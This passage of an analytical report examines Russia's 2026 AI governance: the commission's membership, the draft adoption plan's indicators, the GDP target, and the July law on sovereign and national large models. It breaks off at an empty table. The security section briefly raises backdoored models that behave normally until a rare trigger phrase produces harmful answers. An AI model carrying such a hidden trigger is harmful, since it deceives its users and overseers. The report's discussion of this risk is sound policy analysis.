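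The overlap between the bodies may also limit what the commission can do. The economic and digital development ministers sit on both federal bodies, and the finance and defence ministries and the FSB have members on both. When they cannot agree in the subcommission, much the same group meets again in the commission. The main addition is Oreshkin, so the commission is likely to break a deadlock only when he or Putin cares enough to take a side.

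### Who gains influence

A less favourable view is that the structure lets security officials and the largest companies shape rules that their rivals must follow. The FSB and the defence ministry have seats in both federal bodies, and the commission's task of neutralising threats gives them a reason to object to a foreign model, a foreign partner or an open-source component. A digital minister would struggle to overrule an objection from the FSB director.

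Sberbank and Yandex have access to officials at several levels. Gref and Khudaverdyan sit on the commission, and after its first meeting the Kremlin issued a notice ranking both companies' products among the best in the world. In June both companies took part in a meeting Grigorenko held on tax relief for AI, according to the radio station Business FM. In August officials and leading technology companies met at Digital Economy to discuss the government rules that will implement the July law, including rules on updating models, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Much of the law's effect depends on these rules.

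Then Grigorenko himself went to Sberbank. In November, the bank's supervisory board approved his appointment as deputy chairman of the management board, Vedomosti reported. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the bank had said that he would handle its relations with the federal government and the regions, including the use of AI in the public sector. He oversaw the indicators for ministries and now represents a company that hopes to sell them the AI they need to meet those indicators. He knows which ministries are behind and who makes the decisions, and smaller developers have no one comparable.

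All this shows that the big companies have access, but it is harder to prove that they have control. Governments that want to regulate AI need advice from people who build it, and in Russia most of those people work for a handful of firms. Gref's role also predates the commission, since he co-chaired the economic development ministry's subcommittee years earlier. Grigorenko's question about the purpose of state support suggests that officials do not simply accept what companies ask for. The favoured groups also want different things. The FSB has reasons to prefer more checks, while Sberbank and Yandex, which compete for the same state customers, want to release products quickly.

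The criteria for Russian models will be better evidence than the membership lists of whether the largest firms control the rules. If the criteria require developers to train models from scratch, they will favour companies with their own data centres and shut out small firms that adapt foreign open-weight models. The FSB could support such a requirement for security, and Sberbank and Yandex for profit. Looser criteria would leave more suppliers in the market, which the largest firms would be unlikely to allow if they controlled the rules.

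## The draft plan and its indicators

On 24 November 2026 the government announced that it had a draft of the adoption plan, but by early December it had not published the text. Outsiders know the draft only from press releases, officials' remarks and the news reports that quote them. These describe the plan's main parts and give a rough number of indicators, but do not list the indicators, their annual targets or the cost.

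Prime Minister Mishustin presented the draft at a government session on AI adoption and regulation. He said its measures dealt with specific problems and should bring "tangible results", according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He expects better goods and services, faster work, and lower financial and administrative costs. Almost any AI adoption programme could promise these benefits. Grigorenko's office gave Rossiyskaya Gazeta a more useful account of the plan's contents on 30 September, when the government subcommission reviewed the indicators for 2027–2030.

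### What the draft contains

Each indicator specifies a use of AI, a target value and the agency that has to reach it. More than 170 "project indicators" belong to particular projects. Sectoral indicators measure how far AI has spread within one industry, while cross-sector indicators measure its spread across the whole country and the growth of the AI market. In health care, a project indicator might be the number of hospitals that use AI to examine X-rays, and a sectoral indicator the share of all clinics that use any AI. A ministry can raise the hospital count by buying software for hospitals, but the share of clinics also depends on private owners and regional budgets, so it is harder to control and a better sign of whether AI is spreading.

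**Administrative barriers.** The draft proposes changes to specific rules and procedures that slow down AI, including those on access to data, the conditions in which developers work, the introduction of finished systems, and infrastructure. The subcommission's working groups compiled the list with ministries and people from the AI industry. The economic development ministry's complaints about certification and foreign researchers would fit this list, but officials have not said whether it includes them.

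The plan can only propose these changes. A ministry can rewrite its own procedures, but if the barrier is a federal law, parliament has to amend it. Some barriers also protect people. Rules on medical records slow down a company that needs data to train a diagnostic model, but they keep patients' illnesses private. In his summary of the November session on the website of the newspaper Zavtra, the columnist Mikhail Delyagin writes that regulation cannot be the same everywhere and that AI affecting health and safety needs special requirements. Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentions no patients' or consumers' groups among those who worked on the list.

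One section of the draft covers support for developers and for companies that adopt AI, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives no amounts or conditions. The conditions matter because a grant that a factory could spend only on Russian models would also subsidize the developers of those models.

The plan has a separate part on developing AI agents, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. The digital development ministry is testing Russian services that help officials analyse laws, documents and data, and the government wants to extend the practice to other sectors later. At the November session Mishustin called for wider use of agents for complex tasks and routine work, Vesti reported.

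Officials have not announced any indicator for AI agents, and a good one would be hard to write. The number of agents in a ministry means little, since one may handle a thousand requests a day and another none. The share of tasks that agents finish without human correction would be more informative, but someone would have to check a sample of the work, because an agent can misread a regulation and still produce an answer that looks right.

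Agents also show how hard it is to set yearly targets up to 2030. Pyotr Ototsky of the Presidential Academy, a state university that trains officials, told RIA Novosti that nobody knows what the technology will make possible in 2027–2030. He welcomed the plan as a move from isolated experiments to large-scale use, but said that officials should measure the results, correct the plan when needed and keep experimenting, according to the news agency Prime. He is right that the technology is hard to predict, but a ministry that is about to miss a target can also ask for a "correction". The government could guard against this by publishing the old target next to the new one, with the reason for the change.

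### Why the numbers differ

Between June and October, Grigorenko and his office gave four sets of figures for the state's AI targets.

| Date in 2026 | What officials counted | Sectors | Responsible bodies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Nearly 200 targets | 13 | 20 federal bodies | 2026 |
| 16 July | Indicators, number not given | 19 | Not given | Not given |
| 30 September | More than 170 project indicators | 16 | 32 agencies | 2027–2030 |
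| 8 October | About 170 measures | Not given | Not given | Year by year |

The June and September figures describe different sets of targets. According to IIS, the nearly 200 targets in the June figure apply only to 2026, and officials were already monitoring them while the government worked on the adoption plan. The lower September figure therefore does not mean that ministries cut thirty targets.

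The plan covers more with fewer targets. In 2026 each federal body has an average of about ten targets. Under the plan, each agency has about five project indicators, and the average per sector falls from about fifteen to eleven. A shorter list is easier to check and makes it harder for officials to hide a failure among minor successes, but it also leaves more of a ministry's work unmeasured. It is impossible to say which effect matters more without seeing the list.

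The fall from 19 sectors in July to 16 in September is harder to explain, because both figures seem to refer to the adoption plan. The drafts were still under discussion in July, so officials may have merged or dropped some sectors. Or 19 sectors may have indicators, but only 16 have project indicators, and the September figure covers only those. In July Grigorenko said that the 19 sectors made up practically the whole economy, from finance and public administration to tourism and agriculture, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. If three of them have since been dropped, the plan covers somewhat less of the economy than he described.

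In October Grigorenko spoke of about 170 "measures" instead of indicators. A measure is something an agency does, such as installing a system, while an indicator is a number that shows the agency's progress. He said each measure had a unit of measurement for every year, so the 170 measures and the 170 project indicators are probably the same items. That would be a weakness, because an agency could meet such an indicator by finishing its project on time, even if the new system helped nobody. Grigorenko added that the plan also defines the effect the government should get, so it may measure both completion and results.

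### The timetable

Grigorenko told Vesti on 8 October that he expected the government to adopt the plan "within the next month", which would mean by about 8 November. Vesti's headline and the summary in Vedomosti gave the deadline as the end of October. The government did not adopt the plan by either date.

He had also given a later deadline, saying the government had to adopt the plan in 2026 because officials were already drawing up budgets for it and had in practice begun many of the measures. A delay of a few weeks therefore does little harm to projects already under way, but it does more harm to measurement. If a ministry starts a project before anyone has recorded the initial situation, it will later have nothing reliable to compare the results with.

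Grigorenko's departure probably delayed the draft somewhat. The government's press service said on 19 October that he had asked to move to another job, Vesti reported. Putin relieved him of his post on 22 October, according to RIA Novosti. Chernyshenko took over eight days later, and the draft was ready less than four weeks after that. No official has blamed the delay on Grigorenko's departure, and ministries may just have needed longer to agree.

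Delyagin still called the document a draft on 1 December, and no approval had been reported by 5 December. If the government does not approve it before the new year, the plan's first year will begin without binding values for 2027.

### Putin's "national action plan"

Two days after Mishustin's announcement, Putin made the timetable less certain. At AI Journey on 26 November, he said that Russia should reorganise management, production, the economy and the social sphere so that people and autonomous systems could work together. He therefore proposed renewing the National AI Strategy with a horizon of 2036 and approving "a national action plan in this area", according to the online newspaper Vek. Balakirev (2026) quotes the same sentence in *Putin Proposes Updating Russia's AI Strategy, Designed to Run to 2036*, written for Vesti. The current strategy runs to 2030, so the 2036 date must apply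 to the new version. Putin's national development goals of May 2024 also extend to 2036.

Neither article explains whether the action plan and the adoption plan are the same. The timing suggests that they are, since the government had just finished a national AI plan that needed approval, and in the same speech Putin called for adoption on a larger scale in every area of life. He may have used a looser name for the same plan.

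But the name is different, and he mentioned the plan together with a strategy that would run until 2036, six years longer than the adoption plan. Vek's headline gives 2036 as the end date of the action plan itself, but in the quoted sentence it is the end date of the strategy. A separate action plan would also be normal, since the 2019 strategy had one.

It therefore remains unclear whether the two plans are separate, and this affects the timetable. If they are separate, the government can approve the adoption plan as soon as ministries agree on it. If they are the same, officials may wait for the new strategy so that the plan matches it. They delivered the last revision of the strategy eight and a half months late. They might also have to extend the indicators from 2030 to 2036 and renegotiate them with 32 agencies.

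A new strategy could also replace the 2030 targets before anyone has to account for them. Something similar happened in 2024, when Putin revised the strategy in the same year as its deadline for producing world-class processors.

### The 11 trillion rouble target

The most prominent target for 2030 is economic, and Putin used it in November 2025 to justify the adoption plan. The Peninsula describes it as a "cumulative contribution" by AI of more than 11 trillion roubles to gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of everything a country produces in a year minus the goods and services used up in producing it.

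Russia's GDP was about 200 trillion roubles in 2024, so 11 trillion is 5.5 percent of one year's GDP. If rising prices have brought GDP to around 220 trillion roubles in 2026, the share is 5 percent. Both figures make the target look larger than it probably is, because they compare a contribution accumulated over several years with a single year's GDP. The yearly amount depends on when the count begins and what officials include.

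| Possible meaning of the target | AI's contribution per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 2025–2030, in equal parts | 1.8 trillion roubles | 0.9 percent of GDP in 2024 |
| Total for 2027–2030, in equal parts | 2.75 trillion roubles | 1.4 percent of GDP in 2024 |
| Contribution in 2030 alone | 11 trillion roubles | 3.7 percent of GDP in 2030 |

The last row assumes that GDP grows by 7 percent a year including inflation, reaching about 300 trillion roubles in 2030. The word "cumulative" points to one of the first two rows, but it leaves some doubt, and the target can be modest or very demanding depending on how gains are counted. If AI allows a factory to add an extra billion roubles of value every year from 2025, the total by the end of 2030 is six billion. An official who counted only new gains would record one billion in 2025 and nothing afterwards. Counted this way, the gains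 add up to 11 trillion only once AI contributes 11 trillion a year, as in the last row.

Most of the 11 trillion roubles would have to come from organisations that use AI, because AI developers can supply only a small part. According to Delyagin, sales of services for developing and introducing AI tripled between 2022 and 2025 to almost 37 billion roubles. The strategy's target is 60 billion in 2030. Even at 60 billion a year, six years of sales would total 360 billion, or about 3 percent of the 11 trillion. These sales may leave out systems that large companies build for their own use, but the gap is too wide for those systems to fill.

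Vesti cites a forecast that big companies will spend up to 357 billion roubles on AI in 2027. If they spent that much in each of the plan's four years, the total would be about 1.4 trillion roubles, and reaching the plan's target would require almost eight roubles of extra GDP for every rouble spent. Smaller companies and the state will also spend on AI, so the return needed would be lower.

One way to calculate AI's contribution to GDP is to ask every organisation what it gained from AI and add up the answers. The indicators seem suited to this method, since Grigorenko said in July that they emphasise higher profit and revenue and lower costs. But these gains are not the same as gains in GDP. If a bank replaces clerks with a chatbot and saves a billion roubles in wages, its profit rises by a billion while its employees' income falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the bank also produces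 more or the clerks find other productive work. An online shop that uses better recommendations to win customers from a rival increases its revenue, but total sales in the country may not rise.

GDP is also a poor measure of success in public administration and the social sphere, two of the adoption plan's three areas. Ministries and public hospitals do not sell most of their services, so statisticians usually value their output by what it costs to provide. If AI lets a ministry do the same work with fewer people, its measured output in current prices can fall. A public hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier may save lives without raising GDP that year.

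**Using a model.** Economists often estimate the effect of a new technology without adding up individual reports. A simple version multiplies three numbers:

*gain in GDP = share of GDP from tasks that AI can help with × share of those tasks for which people use it × average cost saving*

Suppose that AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's work, that organisations use it for a fifth of this work, and that it cuts costs there by 15 percent. The gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.9 percent of GDP. With a GDP of 200 trillion roubles, this is 1.8 trillion a year, enough to reach the target between 2025 and 2030. These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If AI cut costs by only 5 percent, the gain would be 0.6 trillion a year, and the total would fall far short of the target. An official who chose the assumptions after 2030 could produce almost any answer. The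 target would be much more credible if the government published its formula and assumptions now.

### Checking one indicator

Parlamentskaya Gazeta's report on the draft compares a result with the plan for one measure, the number of university graduates in AI subjects. Russian universities produced 8,500 in 2025, 20 percent more than planned, so the planned number must have been about 7,100. The measure comes from the strategy and covers training rather than use of AI. It is much simpler than any measure involving profit, but the figure alone does not show that Russia trained more AI specialists than it would have anyway.

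The strategy's baseline is 3,000 graduates in 2022. The number then almost tripled in three years, although a bachelor's degree usually takes four. Two-year master's courses and places that universities added before 2022 can explain some of the growth. Universities may also have renamed existing computer science degrees, which would raise the figure without changing anyone's training. This is worth checking because the planned number for 2025 was two-thirds higher than the old federal project's 2024 target of 4,241 AI specialists. Either the government became much more ambitious or it widened the definition. To rule out a wider definition, statisticians would have to recount the 2022 graduates using the 2025 definition.

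Young people might choose AI because the jobs pay well, whatever the government does. An evaluator could compare universities that received state money with similar ones that did not. The state's Top-AI programme for training advanced specialists is a good candidate for this comparison, with 22 universities and almost 9,500 students. If some universities applied and narrowly missed selection, they would make a fair comparison group. Tax and social insurance records could show how many graduates work in AI a year later and whether they earn more than other computer scientists. Officials should not add the number of students in the programme to the number of graduates, because the students will later be counted as graduates too.

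An auditor from outside the science ministry and the universities would have to check the count. The auditor could draw 400 of the 8,500 graduates at random, confirm their degrees and read their course syllabuses. A sample of this size gives a result within about five percentage points. If more than one graduate in six had learned hardly any AI, the real number would be below the plan, not 20 percent above it as reported.

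### Can the government measure effects?

Grigorenko said in September that the indicators allow officials to move from counting AI products to judging the "real effect" of using them. He had said much the same in June about the targets for 2026. This change would be a great improvement on the old federal project. Yearly values and named agencies also make failures easier to notice. But measuring the effect of AI requires estimating what would have happened without it, and none of the published descriptions explains how agencies should do this.

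A company may credit AI with improvements that had other causes. Delyagin's summary of the November session mentions that AI reduces stoppages and defects in industry. But if a steelworks' defect rate falls from 4 to 3 percent in the year it introduces automatic inspection, and it also bought a new furnace that year, its managers cannot tell from these two numbers how much the AI contributed. They could find out by first installing the system on a randomly chosen half of the production lines. If defects fell to 3 percent on those lines and 3.4 percent on the others, AI would account for only 0.4 points of the improvement. Such trials cost little when a company has to introduce a system in stages anyway, but they are only possible before the system is running everywhere. Many of the plan's measures had begun by October, so it may already be too late to test some of them this way.

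Company accounts are less useful for checking the gains credited to AI than Grigorenko's emphasis on profit suggests. Tax inspectors and auditors check a company's profit, and a company that overstates it may have to pay more tax. But the accounts do not show how much of the profit managers credit to AI, so a state-owned company can raise this share to please a ministry without increasing its tax bill.

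The draft has indicators for projects, sectors and the whole economy, and the regions also have to take part, so several reports can count the same AI system. Suppose a steelworks uses an AI system to save 100 million roubles and pays the developer 30 million of it. If officials add the saving to the developer's revenue, they get 130 million, although the total benefit is 100 million. If the region and the industry ministry also report the saving, the sum can exceed 300 million. Officials could prevent this by giving every project its own ID number and counting its net benefit once.

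Agencies report their own results, and their heads have a reason to make them look good because they know that Putin wants fast adoption. They can do this without inventing figures, by proposing easy targets, counting old software as AI or choosing the most flattering comparison. The two state centres that verify the entries can catch a hospital that does not have the system it reported, but they are less likely to catch an accurate figure that means little, unless they have the right to reject the indicator itself.

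Errors can also make AI look less useful than it is. Staff who use a chatbot without telling their managers will not appear in any report, and a patient who avoids a needless operation may not show up in a hospital's results. An independent evaluation would therefore not necessarily embarrass the government, but the evaluators would need access to the raw data and permission to publish failures as well as successes. The nearly 200 targets for 2026 could be a first trial, because their results should be available early in 2027. If the government publishes each target individually, including those that agencies missed, outsiders will be able to judge how demanding the targets were.

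## The July 2026 law on large AI models

The adoption plan is supposed to create customers for Russian AI, and Federal Law 243-FZ will determine whose models some of those customers may use. The law appeared on Russia's official legal portal on 26 July 2026. It creates two categories of Russian model, sovereign and national, and gives their developers a claim to state support. The government can allow only these models in sensitive systems.

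### From the March draft to the signed text

The digital development ministry held a public consultation on its draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development closes consultation on draft Law*. The draft dealt with AI in general. Both sovereign and national models had to be created by Russians, entirely in Russia and from Russian data, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* (2026).

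A presidential council on civil law found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late June officials had cut the text to 13 articles, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports. They also changed the title from the "fundamentals of state regulation" of AI to "supporting the development" of AI.

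| Subject | March draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models |
| National models | Created entirely in Russia from Russian data | May include foreign components with an open licence |
| "Trusted" models | Separate register | Dropped |
| Cross-border AI services | Ban | Dropped |
| Labels on AI-made content | Compulsory | The user's choice |
| Liability for harm | Special provisions | Left to existing law |
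| Start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with many provisions from 1 March 2027 |

The new rule on national models matters most for the adoption plan. Several of the largest Russian developers adapt Chinese models, and the March wording would have prevented any Russian company that did so from obtaining either status.

The government sent the bill to the State Duma on 25 June, and deputies passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July. According to the legal news agency RAPSI, they removed private individuals from the definition of a developer and narrowed the exemption from copyright. They rejected proposals for an easier route to national status for small and medium-sized businesses and for state data centres where developers could train national models. The upper house approved the law on 17 July.

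### What counts as a large foundation model

The law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, and learns from data to find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict results. It must also serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) by the law firm Pepeliaev Group.

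The number of parameters is the only criterion that is easy to check. The threshold of one billion is low. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up about two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Denuo notes that businesses now use models with three billion or more. A Duma committee asked for the criterion to be reconsidered, but it stayed in the law. Developers have little reason to stay below the threshold, because a smaller model is exempt from few duties and cannot obtain either status.

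The law leaves out much of the AI that the adoption plan may count, such as programs that find tumours in X-rays, forecast demand or recommend products. Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at the Gaidar Institute, cites an estimate that large foundation models make up about 17.2 percent of the world AI market (Gaidar Institute, *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia*, 2026). Senator Ivan Abramov asked whether other kinds of AI would get support too. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Grigorenko replied that the law concentrates on large models at first, but the support measures under discussion would be universal. The law therefore fits the plan for generative AI that Putin described in November 2025 better than the broader plan he ordered in January.

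### Sovereign and national models

Both categories have three requirements in common:

- **Ownership.** The developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship controls more than half of the votes.
- **Location.** Data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies must store the data and process the answers to users' requests.
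- **Content.** The model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A foreign partner can therefore own up to half of a developer, and Denuo sees an opening for joint ventures. That opening may not last, because a separate draft cited by the law firm Firm.One would make AI a strategic activity, which would require foreign investors to get the government's approval.

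The two categories differ in how much the developer may borrow.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| What the Russian developer must control | All characteristics, at every stage of the model's life | "Essential" characteristics, such as structure, software and adjustable parameters |
| Foreign model as a starting point | Not allowed | Allowed with an open licence |
| Repeating the development | The developer must be able to repeat all of it, including the training | Not required |
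| Example given by the digital ministry | GigaChat (Sberbank) | YandexGPT (Yandex) |

The developer of a sovereign model must be able to repeat its training, which starts with a set of numbers, usually random, and adjusts them step by step. According to Denuo, the developer must be able to reproduce these initial numbers too. A company that starts from the finished parameters of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, cannot do this because it has neither Alibaba's training data nor a full record of how Alibaba trained the models.

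It is less clear whether a sovereign model may use foreign software tools. Rossiyskaya Gazeta writes that only domestic components are allowed. Read literally, this would rule out PyTorch, the open-source library that developers worldwide use to train models. The law firms describe a test of control and reproducibility, which a developer could pass with foreign tools if it has the code. Their reading is more plausible, because hardly any large model could meet a literal ban on foreign components.

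### The power to require Russian models

The law allows the government to decide when only sovereign or national models may be used, and to approve exceptions, but it does not order any ministry to use a Russian model. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a "sensitive" area. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in June that Grigorenko's office expected the models to be used first in important parts of critical infrastructure. In banking and finance, the government needs the Bank of Russia's agreement. Other laws and presidential acts can set special rules for defence, policing, diplomacy and public administration, according to the city news agency Moskva.

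Any requirement the government imposes on a sector will not apply until 1 September 2032 to models already in use there on 1 March 2027, provided that the data stays in Russia, according to the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The adoption plan ends in 2030, so a ministry that installs an unmodified Chinese model on Russian servers by the end of February 2027 could use it to meet its indicators in every year of the plan. This makes adoption easier, but it postpones some of the demand for Russian models that Putin wanted the plan to create. It also gives agencies a reason to buy quickly, before they know which Russian models will obtain a status.

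### Data, copyright and labels

Developers of sovereign and national models will be able to train them on data from state information systems. Under draft rules published in November, they could use ready-made datasets or request data not yet in the catalogue. Personal data and legally protected secrets are excluded. Medical and tax records are useful for training mainly because they describe people, so the value of this access will depend on how well agencies can anonymise them.

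These developers may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they have a lawfully obtained copy, or if the work is publicly available and they can analyse it without technical barriers. A company could buy a novel and train on it, but it could not bypass a newspaper's paywall. The law does not provide for payment to authors. Nikolai Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the upper house, wanted parliament to revisit the subject to protect authors' rights.

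The exemption will probably cause trouble for newcomers. It covers only the training of sovereign and national models, but a model can get either status only after it has been trained and experts have examined it. A new developer would have to copy the books first and find out later whether this was legal. The government could solve this with a provisional status, but press accounts of the November drafts do not mention one. A post on the software site Linux.org.ru points out that developers without a status must get permission from rights holders or use only freely licensed material such as Wikipedia.

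People who make pictures, video or sound with a large AI model must be able to add a notice that AI was used. Websites and programs that carry users' posts and advertising must offer the same option if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. Labelling is voluntary, and the Duma voted down an amendment from Communist deputies that would have made it compulsory. Grigorenko presented the law as a way to protect people from deepfakes, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice will not choose to label their recordings, and Grigorenko said that officials were working on further measures against such fraud.

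Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep technical documentation. The law contains no penalties of its own. Chernovol objects that the law endorses risk-based regulation but doesn't define risk levels or assign responsibility for damage. If an AI assistant gives a pensioner wrong advice and she loses a payment, she has to rely on older laws that were not written for such cases.

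### The rules still in draft

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The articles on sovereign and national models, labels and copyright follow on 1 March 2027. On 27 November the digital ministry put the rules that should make them work out for public discussion. Under these drafts, a developer obtains a status in five steps, according to the marketing news site Sostav:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests whether the model complies with the law and the "cultural context".
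2. The developer applies to the digital ministry with the institute's report.
3. The ministry checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
4. The government's commission on digital development decides, on a proposal from its AI subcommission.
5. The ministry enters the model in a public register.

The security agencies can stop any model at the third step, including a national model with Chinese parameters that meets every technical requirement. Sostav mentions no time limits for the steps and no right of appeal.

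The drafts also spell out the independence required of a national model's developer, which must itself control the model's essential characteristics and be free to train it further, changing its functions and properties. In August, when the criteria first became known, CNews predicted that many AI companies would not qualify. A company that adapts an open-weight model seems able to meet the November version, since anyone with the parameters and a suitable licence can change them.

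Press accounts of the package do not mention a list of the systems that must use Russian models. Without such a list, the new categories would bring state support and access to data in March 2027, but no guaranteed customers. In September, Grigorenko told Vesti that the authorities would apply the framework law gradually over several years and deal with problems as they arose.

### How a ministry could choose

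Suppose the labour ministry wants an AI assistant to draft replies to letters about pensions. It has three offers: a model that a Russian company trained from scratch, a Russian model built on Qwen, and a foreign service that runs on servers abroad. Which of these the law allows depends on what the government has required for that kind of system.

| Government requirement | Model trained from scratch in Russia | Russian model built on Qwen | Foreign service |
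|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sovereign or national model | Allowed with either status | Allowed with national status | Not allowed |
| Sovereign model only | Allowed with sovereign status | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Either requirement, but the model was in use on 1 March 2027 | Allowed until September 2032 if data stays in Russia | Allowed until September 2032 if data stays in Russia | Not allowed, because data leaves Russia |

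The ministry cannot use a model where a status is compulsory if its developer has not completed the five steps, even if the developer is Russian and trained the model from scratch.

In early December 2026 the ministry is in the first row, so the law does not prevent it from choosing the foreign service. That would still be a bad choice, because the letters contain personal data, which other Russian laws protect, and the foreign company could refuse to serve a Russian ministry.

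The ministry could also download Qwen and run it on its own servers without a developer. An unmodified copy could not become a national model, because no Russian company would have determined its characteristics. But the law also counts a company that modifies an existing model as a developer. How much a company would have to change Qwen for it to qualify as a national model depends on the government's final list of essential characteristics.

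### Where Russian models come from

On 24 November Mishustin said that Russia has the whole technological chain it needs to create its own world-class AI models, Vesti reported. That would mean it needs no foreign components, not even open ones, but Russian developers do use them.

Yandex has written in its documentation that it started training one model from the parameters of Qwen-2.5-32B, and its Alice AI model from those of a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). It said that training Alice AI this way takes "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random numbers. If training from scratch took ten months, this method would take about one, with a similar saving in the use of scarce chips.

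Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested several models and concluded that T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0, MTS's Cotype and Wildberries' BerryLM also build on Qwen. These tests, which bne IntelliNews describes only briefly, are weaker evidence than Yandex's own statement. Building on Qwen does not show that these companies are unable to train a model from scratch, because a company with limited money has little reason to repeat work that Alibaba gives away.

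GigaChat is the exception in these tests. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, its developers acknowledged that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, "inspired" it. They were probably referring to its design, meaning how the parts of the model connect and pass on information. A developer can copy a published design and still train all the parameters itself. GigaChat is therefore good evidence that at least one Russian company can train a large model without starting from foreign parameters, which supports part of Mishustin's claim.

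There is much less evidence that such a model is world-class. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat could not solve some fairly basic tasks. This counts only slightly against Mishustin's claim, because bne IntelliNews gives neither the number of tasks nor other models' scores, and good models sometimes fail easy questions too. A fair test would give GigaChat, Alice AI and Qwen the same several hundred unpublished tasks in Russian, and judges would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing Alice AI with Qwen would show how much Yandex's training had added, and comparing GigaChat with Qwen would show what a ministry loses or gains by having to use a sovereign model.

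The claim is also wrong about hardware, since Russia has no chips of its own. Sergey Boyarsky, head of the Duma's information policy committee, went further than Mishustin when he presented the bill, naming Russia as one of three countries in the AI race, with China and the United States. The economic development ministry, however, places Russia behind the other two.

bne IntelliNews concludes that the law exposes how little sovereign AI Russia has. That is fair for sovereign models, of which GigaChat may be the only large one. But the signed law does not treat the others as failures, because models built on Qwen can still become national.

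### Security and control

Grigorenko defended the law in the upper house as a matter of digital sovereignty and security. He said that countries, not just companies, now compete in AI, and that access to many foreign models is restricted. Life reports that Putin has similarly said Russia must not depend on an external "off switch".

This is a good reason not to run a ministry on a foreign service, whose provider could read the ministry's letters and cut off access overnight. It is a much weaker reason to reject an open-weight model on Russian servers, because nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy or see what it processes. National models therefore provide most of the security of sovereign ones at a much lower cost.

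Some risks remain. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it meets a rare phrase that makes it give harmful answers, and inspectors would struggle to find such a trigger among 235 billion parameters. Russian developers also depend on what Chinese companies publish next. If Alibaba stopped releasing its best models, Yandex could keep using the old ones but would have to pay for further progress itself. These are reasons to keep at least one sovereign model in reserve and to use it in systems where a hidden fault could be disastrous, such as the control of a power grid, but not to require it for pension letters.

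The law also serves Putin's aim of guaranteed demand for Russian models. Grigorenko said he wanted to encourage the use of Russian AI in critical fields. But a supplier with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve. The government can keep Sberbank, Yandex and others competing by accepting both categories. If it required sovereign models everywhere, ministries might have only GigaChat to choose from. Sberbank, Grigorenko's new employer, would benefit most from such a rule.

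### Favour to large companies

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, objected that the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. Firm.One is more cautious but also sees a risk to competition. It argues that developers already need huge investment, computing power and data to enter the market, and that the law adds state support and reserved customers for those who obtain a status.

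The open licence rule is the best answer to Kasperskaya's argument. It lets T-Bank, MTS and Wildberries also apply for national status, and a small company can adapt Qwen without paying for the original training. The law requires a Russian-owned data centre in Russia, but the developer can rent space there. Firm.One says the competition authority could also act against a dominant developer that refused access to data without good reason or discriminated against others.

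Small companies are still at a disadvantage. A bank can assign lawyers to the five steps and wait a year, while a firm with ten employees may run out of money first. The Duma rejected a simplified procedure that could have made this easier. The law may therefore lead to competition among five or six large companies. That would be better than the monopoly Kasperskaya predicts, but worse for small developers than before the law, when they needed no status.

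She also criticised the law for ignoring security and for giving citizens no right to refuse AI or to be protected from automatic decisions about their rights. InfoWatch works in information security and could profit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. The law gives developers duties and subsidies but offers almost nothing to the people whose applications an AI system processes. Grigorenko replied that the government prefers "small steps" because technology comes first and rules follow. That is sensible for technical standards, which date quickly, but a right to have a person review a refused pension would not become outdated when the models improve.

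### Traditional values

Russia's traditional values, which Putin listed in a 2022 decree, include patriotism, strong families, mercy and historical memory. In its account of the law, *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by a Ukrainian advocacy group, argues that political pressure forces companies to keep adjusting their models and gradually turns them into instruments of state propaganda. The group belongs to one side of the war, but the concern does not depend on its motives, because values this general leave officials free to object to almost any answer about history, the war or family life.

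Defenders of the requirement can reply that every developer already decides what its model should refuse to say, and that the law imposes it only on models that seek a status. But a developer that wants state customers has no real choice about the status. Although the ministry wants a scientific institute to carry out the test, not the police, the institute can only apply the criteria it receives.

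The test is also technically difficult. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, and a small change in wording can change the opinion it gives, so experts can only check a sample. Later training may also change the answers. The easiest way for a developer to pass is to make the model avoid sensitive subjects. This would hardly affect the labour ministry's pension letters, but in a school the same model would not discuss much of twentieth-century history.

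## AI in ministries, clinics and schools

Most federal agencies will start the adoption plan from a low base. In 2024 the Presidential Academy (RANEPA) rated 52 of them in its *AI Maturity Index of Federal Executive Authorities*. It placed 32 at the lowest of four levels, which it describes as a failure to understand why AI is needed. Seven more agencies, including the statistics service and the science and higher education ministry, did not fill in the questionnaire.

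| Level | Points | Agencies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
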